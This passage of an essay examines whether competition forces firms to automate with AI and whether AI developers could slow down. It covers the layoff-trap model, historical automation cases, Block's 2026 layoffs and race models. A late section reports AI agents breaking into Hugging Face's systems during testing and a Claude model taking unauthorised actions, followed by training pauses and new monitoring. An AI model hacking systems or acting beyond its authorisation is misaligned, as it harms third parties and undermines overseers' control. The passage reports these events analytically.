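This is clearest if AI is so easy to install that *k* is zero. Suppose there are two firms, *s* is 0.4 and *ℓ* is 0.5. If only one firm automates, it gains 0.15 per task and the other loses 0.25. If both do, each loses 0.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm is better off automating whether or not the other does, but both would be better off if neither automated than if both did.

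More capable AI makes the problem worse. If AI also produces more per task than a person does, a firm that automates further than its rivals takes some of their customers. But every firm does the same, so the gains cancel out and only the extra automation remains. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that prices would also fall, letting people buy more with what they had, so better AI might still leave them better off overall.

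### What it costs to hold back

A firm that holds back alone seems to lose little under Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's equations, although they write that no firm can afford to do so. Suppose that one of the ten firms automates only 35% of its tasks while the other nine automate 66.5%. By the profit formula, this restraint costs the firm about 5% of its original wage bill. Stopping at 60% costs it only about 0.2%. In the basic version of the model, the firm doesn't lose any customers either, because all the firms produce the same amount and divide the revenue equally.

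Whether a firm could survive such a loss depends on how much profit it made before. In Alchian's account, firms need only positive profits, so an owner could hold back from automating and stay in business if margins were comfortable, but not if they were thin. Even with comfortable margins, shareholders might not tolerate this for long. Once AI lets firms produce more, those that hold back also lose customers, and the trap begins to look more like selection.

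Both counterfactual questions therefore have partial answers. Another owner in the same post could have automated somewhat less and, in many firms, kept it. Without rivals, the same owner would have automated 35% of the tasks instead of 66.5%. Competition explains a little under half of the automation in this example, and the owner would have wanted the rest anyway.

The monopolist's self-restraint depends on workers spending half their income on their own sector's products, which is plausible only if the "sector" is a large part of the economy. An insurer's claims staff, for example, spend little of their pay on insurance. Even without competitors, the insurer would ignore most of the spending its layoffs destroyed, because supermarkets and landlords would bear the loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a single-sector model understates the damage for this reason. A company large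 enough to bear the whole loss would itself be an extreme case of power concentration.

### Why most of the remedies fail in the model

Most policies proposed for automation don't change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have lost a job. It raises total spending, and therefore every firm's profit, but by the same amount however much the firm automates. If the higher profits attract new firms, the market becomes more fragmented, and the gap between how much firms automate and how much would benefit them jointly can widen. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. A firm that keeps 70% of its profit makes the same choices as one that keeps all of it, because the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it.

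The table works out the main remedies for ten firms, again with *s* at 0.7, *ℓ* at 0.35 and *k* at 1.

| Policy | Tasks the firms automate | Tasks they would automate if they decided together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises replaced income from 30% to 60% | 68% | 50% |
| Giving workers all the profits | 63.6% | 35% |
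| An agreement among nine of the ten | 38.5% for the nine, 66.5% for the tenth | 35% |
| A tax of 0.315 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

Retraining counts as a partial success in the paper because it moves the two columns closer together. But they move closer because people who quickly find good new jobs keep spending, which makes more automation worthwhile for everybody. Firms still automate slightly more than before. This is a real improvement for someone who worries about losing wages. For someone who worries that employers and governments will stop needing people, whether it is an improvement depends on whether the new jobs give workers the leverage the old ones did.

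Profit-sharing reduces automation a little, since workers spend some of their share in the same market. But even if workers received all the profits, the ten firms would still automate nearly 64% of their tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because it would pay out the whole sum and get back only a tenth of the extra spending.

Severance pay makes automation more expensive and gives laid-off workers some income. But bargaining between a firm and its own workers doesn't address most of the harm, which falls on rival firms whose owners take no part in the bargaining.

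In theory, an agreement among nearly all the firms would do much better, but each member would gain by leaving it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a firm can't easily check how much its rivals have automated, and that punishing a rival comes too late once it has dismantled a department. Both problems seem more serious for thousands of employers than for a few companies that watch one another closely. The formal analysis covers only a single round of decisions.

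The tax on each automated task works because it changes the decision that causes the problem, which is how much each firm automates. A firm already bears a tenth of the lost spending, or 0.035. The tax charges it for the other nine tenths, so it automates only as much as the ten firms would have chosen if they had decided together. The government would have to know how much each firm had automated, which it could try to work out from payroll and purchasing records. Firms might also move the automated work abroad if only one country had the tax.

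### One exit or several

In *Situational determinism in economics* (1972), the philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis compared choices under competition to leaving a crowded hall when the fire alarm goes off. If the hall has a single door, one can predict where everybody will go without knowing anything about them. If it has four, one needs to know who panics, who follows the crowd and who remembers the way in. Latsis thought much of economics described people as if they were always in a hall with a single door.

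When people have only one viable option, their character and motives aren't needed to explain what they do. Latsis compares this to the way a car's suspension and a parachutist's legs both absorb shock, though they are nothing alike inside. The last tomato growers to buy a harvester had only one viable option, while McCormick had several.

Langlois (1985), in *Rationality, institutions, and explanation*, argues that models of this kind give a single answer only because the economist has already decided what the person wants and which options are available. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, thinks critics were right to fault the way Latsis argued for an alternative, but still finds the distinction useful for showing how much economists want models with only one possible outcome.

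Langlois's point applies to the layoff trap, where owners want profit and can decide only how many tasks to automate. A real owner might use AI to offer something new and keep the staff to sell it, or might join other owners in asking for a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have shown that their assumptions leave owners only one course of action, but not that insurers or law firms are in that position.

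The model assumes that displaced workers recover a fixed fraction of their lost income, and it includes no new tasks for them to move into. If that fraction rose above one, because the new jobs paid better than the old, competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely for now, since workers who lost their jobs in earlier waves suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

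Falling wages could also slow automation, because firms gain less from replacing cheaper workers. But they would stop it fully only when pay had dropped almost to the cost of the machines, and by then workers would have little to spend even if they kept their jobs.

The firms are also identical, so they gain or lose together and none drives another out of the market. Real firms differ, and those best at using AI may profit from the race even while the average firm loses. Their motives may therefore differ too, since an average firm may wish the race had never started while the leader has reasons to keep it going.

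### Does a firm have to adopt AI to survive?

Most of the argument about discretion depends on this question, but there is little direct evidence on it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, and that AI was a main reason in over half the cases. They also cite research that found large productivity gains from AI. These findings support the claim that firms have an incentive to automate, but they don't show that the companies would have failed if they had kept the staff. Chief executives also have an obvious reason to attribute layoffs to AI rather than admit that they hired too many people.

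Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rely on a study by Li, Huang and Shi for the claim that competitive pressure speeds up adoption. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the study as finding that firms under scrutiny over labour issues invest specifically in AI automation. Such scrutiny is a different kind of pressure from competition, and a firm could face it without having any rivals.

In their model, a trap operating at full strength would cause mass layoffs while profits fell, whereas a technology that cuts costs is normally expected to raise profits. They say this would take more and faster displacement than has happened so far, and they present the trap as a weakness in the economy that might become serious. They suggest looking for it in customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms, where regulators already collect detailed reports.

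A good test of selection would take firms that were alike before they had access to AI and compare how many adopters and non-adopters closed. Comparing today's adopters with all other firms would mislead, because early adopters may have been larger or better run to begin with. Luck can also be mistaken for an advantage. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early winner loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by chance alone. A few thriving companies that automated early are likewise weak evidence that automation helps firms survive, unless we also know how many others tried it and failed.

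Until someone does this work, each firm that says "we had no choice" has to support the claim with its own figures. The claim is most believable from a small firm with thin margins whose rivals have already cut prices, and much less believable from a company that has just reported record profits.

### Would a trapped firm want a way out?

Every owner in the layoff trap automates despite foreseeing that workers will lose their income. But the owners gain nothing from the workers' weakness. They would automate just as much if there were no unions to weaken, and they would be richer if the workers had kept more of their pay. These owners aren't aggrandizers, however much influence the workers lose.

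The model also suggests a way to tell such owners from people who want the power. A trapped firm should welcome a rule that also binds all its rivals. With ten firms, each firm's profit would rise by 6.1% of the original wage bill under the tax of 0.315 on each automated task, compared with 1.2% without it, if the government returned the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums. If the government kept the revenue, profit would fall to 4.9% below where it started, so a firm could oppose that version for purely financial reasons.

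A firm that opposed the tax even with the money returned would be harder to excuse. Its motive could still be profit alone if it were well ahead of its rivals in using AI and expected to beat them, but that wouldn't explain opposition from a firm level with its rivals.

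## Automation chosen to gain control over workers

Unlike the owners in the layoff trap, many real employers gain when workers lose leverage, because workers who can strike, quit or talk to a journalist can push up wages and obstruct decisions. An employer might therefore automate partly to weaken workers, as McCormick did. But an employer who only wants money will often buy the same machine.

### Factories and machine tools

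*What do Bosses Do?* (Marglin, 1974) argued that employers organised work to secure their own position, not because their methods were more efficient. Before factories, merchants sent materials to people who worked at home. On Marglin's account, the merchants split production into small steps so that no worker could make a whole product and sell it without them. Factories later let owners set workers' hours and watch them work.

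The argument depends on the difference between efficiency and profit. Suppose a weaver at home works 50 hours a week and makes 10 yards of cloth. In a factory, the same weaver works 65 hours for the same weekly pay and makes 13 yards. The weaver makes a fifth of a yard an hour in both places, so the factory is no more efficient, but labour costs the owner 23% less per yard. The owner can undersell merchants who rely on home workers, and a merchant who doesn't want to supervise anyone may have to open a factory too.

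Marglin's critics ask why workers didn't hire the machines and expertise themselves and keep the profit, if employers added nothing. Perhaps nobody would lend them the money. But some of these critics also think Marglin misread the history, so his account is weak evidence about what employers wanted.

The historian David Noble studied a more recent case, the automation of machine tools, which cut metal into parts. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate them. In record-playback, which General Electric developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made a part once while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, a programmer described the part's shape mathematically and converted the description into commands for the machine. Record-playback needed a machinist's skill for each new part, while numerical control let managers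 move that work to an office.

In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) rejected technological determinism as an explanation for why numerical control prevailed. He thought managers favoured it partly because it gave them power over the machinists.

History gives him some support, because the market never properly compared the two. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959. Lecture notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* put the military's spending on development alone at $62 million, and describe machines that performed poorly and cost too much for small firms. The developers had assumed that writing the programs would be trivial, because they didn't realise how much machinists knew. In Rough Type's *The politics of programming*, the writer Nicholas Carr writes that numerical control was "declared the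 victor before competition even began", and that General Electric and Westinghouse rushed to adopt it without giving alternatives a chance.

But military funding could also explain the result, even if nobody wanted to control machinists. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts, and a program could describe curves that nobody could cut by hand, while record-playback could only repeat what a machinist had done. Record-playback also had technical shortcomings early on. The Air Force may have cared little about the price of the tools because it needed better aircraft.

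Noble's 1984 book on the subject had a polarized reception, according to the Society for the History of Technology. Two writers disputed its gloomier conclusions in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, wrote that aerospace firms and similar bureaucracies owned fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use. Most were in job shops, small workshops that make parts to order, where Kuttner thought the machines made the work more skilled. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills people.

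Kuttner's objection supports Noble's claim that the aerospace firms had a choice about how to organise the work. If small shops could use numerical control without taking skill away from their workers, then the machine didn't force the aerospace firms to separate programming from cutting. Their motive is less clear than McCormick's, because a firm with hundreds of similar machines might put its programmers in one office just to save money.

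### Why employers automate well-paid jobs

Economists use the word "rent" for the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. A worker may earn a rent because a union bargained for it or because a licence keeps other people out of the job. Some employers also pay extra to staff they can't easily supervise, to give them a reason to work hard and keep the job. Higher pay for scarce skills or dangerous work doesn't count as a rent.

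Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that a firm has more reason to automate a job when its pay includes a rent, meaning pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere. The firm compares the machine's cost with the worker's full wage. For the economy as a whole, the right comparison is with the smaller amount the worker could produce in another job.

Suppose two people do equally demanding work and could each earn $20 an hour elsewhere. One earns $27 because of a union contract, and the other earns $20. If a machine replaces either of them, that person soon finds another job at $20. The table shows the hourly result of replacing each worker with a machine that costs $18 or $25 an hour.

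| Wage | Cost of the machine | Employer's gain | Worker's loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27 | $18 | $9 | $7 | $2 |
| $27 | $25 | $2 | $7 | −$5 |
| $20 | $18 | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| $20 | $25 | The employer keeps the worker | $0 | $0 |

The $18 machine makes the economy $2 an hour better off whichever job it takes over, but the employer gains more than four times as much by automating the union job. The $25 machine is wasteful because it costs more than the $20 worth of other work that it frees the person to do. The employer still buys it to replace the union member because it costs less than $27.

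To look for this effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They estimated the share of each group's work that automation took over between 1980 and 2016. They based this on the industries where the group worked in 1980, how much of its work there was routine, and how far robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery had reduced labour's share of each industry's income. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

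When a group of workers lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks to automation than other groups of similar education and sex, its average wage fell by about 20% relative to theirs, after adjusting for how their industries fared. That could simply mean employers needed those workers less. But in a simpler comparison, the same loss of tasks went with a wage fall of about 16% for the lower-paid members of a group and 25% to 30% for those between the 70th and 90th percentiles. One would expect this pattern if automation had removed the jobs that paid rents. The pattern remained, slightly weaker, when Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted wages for how pleasant or meaningful the work was.

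They also identified high-rent jobs directly, for example from low quit rates, since people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. Groups exposed to automation had moved out of these jobs faster than other groups. On average, the jobs lost to automation had paid about 35% more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016 to automation, and about a fifth of that 52% to lost rents. They estimate that automation's cost savings would have raised productivity by 3% over that period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of the gain. In the example of the $18 machine and the union job, the worker's loss cancels $7 of the employer's $9 saving, or about 78%, which is within that range.

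These estimates rest on strong assumptions. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that only routine work was automated and that, within an industry, every group lost its routine work at the same rate. They also assume that the lower-paid part of each group earned no rents. The 35% includes rents of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much of the extra pay came from workers' power.

Still, the theory explains why motives are hard to tell apart. A union's leverage appears in the employer's accounts as a higher wage, so an employer who wants only to save money will pick the same jobs to automate as one who wants to break the union. Either employer could want this without facing competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that rents would distort the decision of a single firm in isolation, whereas the trap they describe arises only when firms compete.

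The second row of the table suggests a way to tell the two employers apart. If the machine costs $25, the union member could offer to work for $24. The worker would still earn $4 more than another job pays, and the employer would save $3 instead of $2. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that wages are too rigid for this, and national contracts or licensing rules often make them so. But if workers make this offer and the employer buys the machine anyway, cost doesn't explain the purchase well. The employer might doubt that the lower wage would last, or might want to get rid of the union.

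### When the press reports on working conditions

Workers can also act as a check on their employers by making their treatment public. Li, Huang and Shi (2025), in *Forced to Change?*, studied what publicly traded American companies did after the media exposed a labour problem such as discrimination or unsafe work. They used a database of such incidents from 2010 to 2018 and measured each company's investment in AI by the number of its job advertisements for people with AI skills. The main sample had 18,759 observations, each of one company in one year.

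Companies did not place more AI advertisements in the year of the exposure, but they placed about 15% more in the following year and 18% more in the year after that. These figures compare each company with itself over time and allow for trends in its industry. Other spending on information technology did not rise similarly, so the companies weren't simply modernising. They aimed the investment particularly at highly skilled work and later used less labour, so Li, Huang and Shi infer that they wanted to replace people rather than help them work better.

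The link between media exposure and AI investment is less certain than it appears from the main figures. Exposed companies were much larger than the others, and a third of them engaged in collective bargaining, compared with about a tenth of the rest. When Li, Huang and Shi reweighted the sample so that the two groups matched on average, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant. It was also only marginally significant when they modelled which companies were likely to attract exposure. However, the two groups followed similar trends for three years before the exposure, which makes it less likely that the exposed companies were about to invest in AI anyway.

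Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show why managers reacted this way. A scandal makes staff more expensive because the company may face lawsuits, higher pay or the cost of fixing what was wrong. Both a manager who cares only about costs and one who wants fewer employees who could complain would then reconsider automation.

In the University of Miami's *Labor feeling the squeeze from AI's advance* (2025), Huang cites Uber, which invested more in driverless cars after its drivers tried to unionise and sued over their employment status. But Uber would have liked to stop paying drivers even if none had complained. Shi offers a different motive in the same article, saying that firms that imagine their competitors have the technology must adopt it too to cut costs, though the study didn't test this.

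Evidence on unions complicates the idea that firms automate to escape workers' power. In *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, Park, Lee and colleagues followed American public companies before and after their workers unionised, and found that unionisation was associated with more cautious investment in AI. Companies were most cautious where staff felt insecure and where AI could disrupt more of the work. If employers mainly used AI to escape organised workers, one might expect unionisation to be associated with bolder investment.

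A union gives an employer more reason to automate but also makes automating harder. A news report about bad conditions only adds to the reason, because it embarrasses the company but gives the staff no say over what it buys. This difference would reconcile the two findings, although neither study tested it. It would also mean that unions still limited automation in the companies studied by Park and colleagues. They found that AI investment raised a company's value more where there was a union, so the limits may even have benefited the owners.

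### Block's layoffs

On 26 February 2026 the payments company Block announced that it was cutting its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026). Block appears to be the unnamed company in Butterick's example of layoffs.

Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, explained the decision in its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, writing that a much smaller team with AI tools could do more and do it better. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year, and said he would rather get there "honestly and on our own terms" than be "forced into it reactively".

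Those words and Block's accounts make it hard to argue that competition left the company no choice in February. Its gross profit grew 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion, and its operating income was $1.71 billion. In the same letter, it raised its forecast for 2026.

Another chief executive would very probably have acted differently and kept the job, at least for a while. According to Fortune (2026), Block's leaders weighed one "bold, decisive" restructuring against a series of steps. Someone more cautious could have chosen the slower route while profits grew. Shareholders had reason to be impatient, since the share price had lagged, but satisfying them did not require dismissing four in ten employees at once.

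It is harder to say whether Dorsey would have done the same without rivals, since a monopolist would also have had reason to save 4,000 salaries. But his prediction about other companies resembles what Dafoe calls vicarious selection, in which managers act on a defeat they only imagine. A month later, in the essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and the investor Roelof Botha warned that a company with no special understanding of its own can cut staff and improve its margins for a few quarters, but that "something smarter" will eventually absorb it. They present AI as a way to gain speed, which they regard as a lasting competitive advantage.

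The essay also describes a change in who holds information and authority. Dorsey and Botha argue that organisations from the Roman army onwards needed layers of managers because one leader can direct only a few people, so somebody had to carry information up and down. At Block, staff work remotely and leave a record of their decisions, discussions and code. An AI system would use those records to maintain an up-to-date picture of the whole business, and the company would have no permanent layer of middle managers.

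Middle managers can delay a bad order or warn against it, so removing them removes a check on the chief executive. The records would also show in detail what everybody is doing, which Marglin's factory owners could learn only by bringing people under one roof. Dorsey and Botha instead expect ordinary staff to gain autonomy, because they would have the information to act without waiting for permission. The two would also leave ethical and high-stakes decisions to people. Who gains in practice will depend on who can change the system and see everything it records. Nothing in the letter or the essay suggests that Dorsey cut staff to weaken them, so on this evidence any loss of their leverage is at most a side effect he foresaw.

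### AI as an excuse

Block's layoffs led some observers to suspect that companies were passing off ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress, according to Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026). Block's recent history makes this plausible. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that the company was telling hundreds of employees during annual performance reviews that they might lose their jobs.

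Block had also invested heavily in AI and built its own tool, Goose. Its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune that she didn't think the cuts were "about bloat". Gross profit per employee had risen from roughly $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets. But the projected increase for 2026 comes mostly from having fewer employees, so it would happen even if AI did none of the departed employees' work, as long as customers kept using Block's products.

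Better evidence would come from inside the company. If AI had taken over the work, the deepest cuts should have fallen on teams whose work AI could do, and Block should be able to maintain its products without rehiring people or sending the work to contractors. If AI was an excuse, the deepest cuts would more likely have fallen on expensive or unsuccessful projects, whether or not AI was useful there.

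If Block simply hired too many people, its layoffs are poor evidence that companies can now do without staff. But they still show an executive making a choice and presenting it as the result of technological change. That excuse may also lead the remaining employees to ask for less, if they come to believe that a machine could replace them, even if the belief is false.

Some executives give savings as their reason for automating, rather than rivals or the company's future. The head of the software firm Salesforce, which replaced 4,000 customer-support staff with AI agents, said "I need less heads" in a news report that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite. Surveys that ask managers why they adopted AI need the same careful reading as the letters and interviews. Managers can avoid most of the blame by saying that competitors left them no choice, and hardly any would admit to wanting a weaker workforce.

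### When competition rewards control

When control is expensive, employers who want it for its own sake have the most freedom to pursue it if their rivals are weak or somebody else is paying. McCormick's expensive machines would have put him at a disadvantage against strong competitors. The numerical control programme could survive its early failures because the military paid for it.

Competition rewards employers for gaining control over workers when doing so saves money. An employer who replaces a $27 union member with an $18 machine has a cost advantage over one who keeps paying the union wage, and may grow faster. As unionized employers lose business, the union loses members. Competition can then weaken unions across an industry even if most of the surviving owners never thought about power.

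An owner who replaces high-rent workers in a profitable firm usually could have kept them, and would usually have wanted the savings even without rivals. As with the tomato growers, these answers to the two counterfactual questions can't distinguish greed from a desire for power. It would be stronger evidence of aggrandizement if the owner paid extra for control, for example by buying machines that cost more than the workers, or turned down the workers' offer of a pay cut that would have eliminated the savings from automating.

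The fifth condition for aggrandizement, that each step makes the next one easier, can hold even when a company doesn't automate to gain control over workers. Li, Huang and Shi found that companies that invested in AI used less labour and had fewer labour problems exposed in the media afterwards. These companies may have treated their remaining staff better, but a company with fewer employees also has fewer people who could report a problem. The next round of automation may then meet less resistance, whether or not anyone planned it.

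## Whether AI developers could slow down

AI developers also say that rivals limit their choices. Their decisions matter more than any one employer's because a few developers supply AI to thousands of firms and governments. If developers could slow down and stay in business, everyone else would have more time to adapt.

### The case for staying in front

Developers usually argue that somebody will build very powerful AI, because many groups know how and the rewards are enormous. If a careful company stops, they say, its customers and researchers will go elsewhere, and groups that take more risks will build the technology about as soon. They conclude that the careful company should keep building and stay near the front, where it has the most influence over rivals and governments.

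Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on a version of this reasoning. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company shows that good practices are possible and market forces push others to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

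Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in order to race to the top, and that this leads others to run both races. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can still set an example, which weakens the case for being first.

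In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley put illustrative numbers on the argument against stopping alone. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% of the time when anyone else in the race does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping while the others continued.

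But the same numbers can favour slowing down. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 68%. If extra care raised Anthropic's own odds from 80% to 85% but cut its chance of being first from 40% to 35%, the overall chance would rise slightly, to just under 69%. So an argument against stopping is not enough to decide how fast to go. The argument also depends on the other developers' odds being fixed, although Anthropic's presence may be lowering them by making those developers hurry. And any company that believes it is the careful one can make the same argument.

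### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this reasoning mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

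A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *es* is greater than Δ, so the leader can safely choose at most

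s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. The leader's room for caution is its lead divided by its rival's enmity.

For illustration, suppose full precautions would cost a developer twelve months. The table gives the chance that the leader's AI avoids a disaster.

| Lead over the runner-up | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 6 months | 100% | 50% |
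| 12 months | 100% | 100% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, because the two best are then likely to be closer together. More surprisingly, information about the teams' skill also makes it more dangerous, because a leader who knows that a rival is just behind takes almost no precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and differences in skill that can be as large as the slowdown from full precautions, the average risk of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's skill and 67% if everybody knows everyone's.

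The model leaves out agreements between the teams and assumes that a single winner takes everything. A company that expects to share the market has less reason to cut corners. Even so, when a developer says it cannot slow down, the model gives reason to check how large its lead is and how bad it and its rivals think losing would be.

### Talk of a race

The second of these is a belief, and what people say can change it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the language of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it encourages haste and makes it harder to discuss caution openly. It could also start a race, since a country that hears its rival means to dominate has reason to speed up. They suggested describing AI as a shared undertaking instead.

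Amodei's essays show how hard it is to discuss the AI race without encouraging it. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which gives Chinese developers a reason to hurry. But he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he could hardly argue for slowing a race without mentioning it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism of race rhetoric applies best to people who cite the race to dismiss proposals to slow down.

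A race can also continue after the rival has dropped out. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed and finished the bomb.

One test of whether fear of rivals is driving a developer is therefore whether it slows down when those rivals fall behind. RogerDearnaley thinks this is partly what happened in 2026. He suggests that American companies made it harder for Chinese developers to train on their models' outputs, that the Chinese developers started to fall behind, and that the American companies then became more willing to slow down. This is a reader's guess, and there were more immediate reasons for caution that year.

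### From forced pauses to a planned delay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. When Fortune (2026) reported this on 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and OpenAI said it would not pass the extra cost on to customers. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

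About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had meanwhile signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

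These pauses show that both companies could stop part of their work for weeks and remain in business. They are weaker evidence of what either would do without a scandal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that more capable versions of the agents in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry agree on limits, and that the United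 States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

Amodei's November essay starts from the claim that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Anthropic also paused some model launches and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

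Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. He puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so the same delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Fear of authoritarian states therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic limited the delay to six weeks. Competition from other American companies limits a delay sooner, and the US government could regulate those companies.

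### How much the delay slows AI

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the delay achieves much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model estimates the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even five days would be a small part of the six-week delay. Anthropic's other research continues, so much of the progress that would have gone into the AI model still happens.

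Waiting before using a new model for research has a larger effect, because it slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for two such waiting periods, if developers kept to them while AI took over AI research. Amodei proposes legally requiring the longer one.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
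|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Both estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's group also has a position to defend, since it wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate with China. It thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

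Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because a model that arrives six weeks late can lose customers to a competitor even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But if the delay has little effect on Anthropic's research, it is weak evidence of how the company would behave if caution meant losing the lead.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would tempt an insider to expose it. The embedded evaluators could help establish whether the delay was real, if they can see the training schedule and are free to talk about it.

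### A common limit on capability

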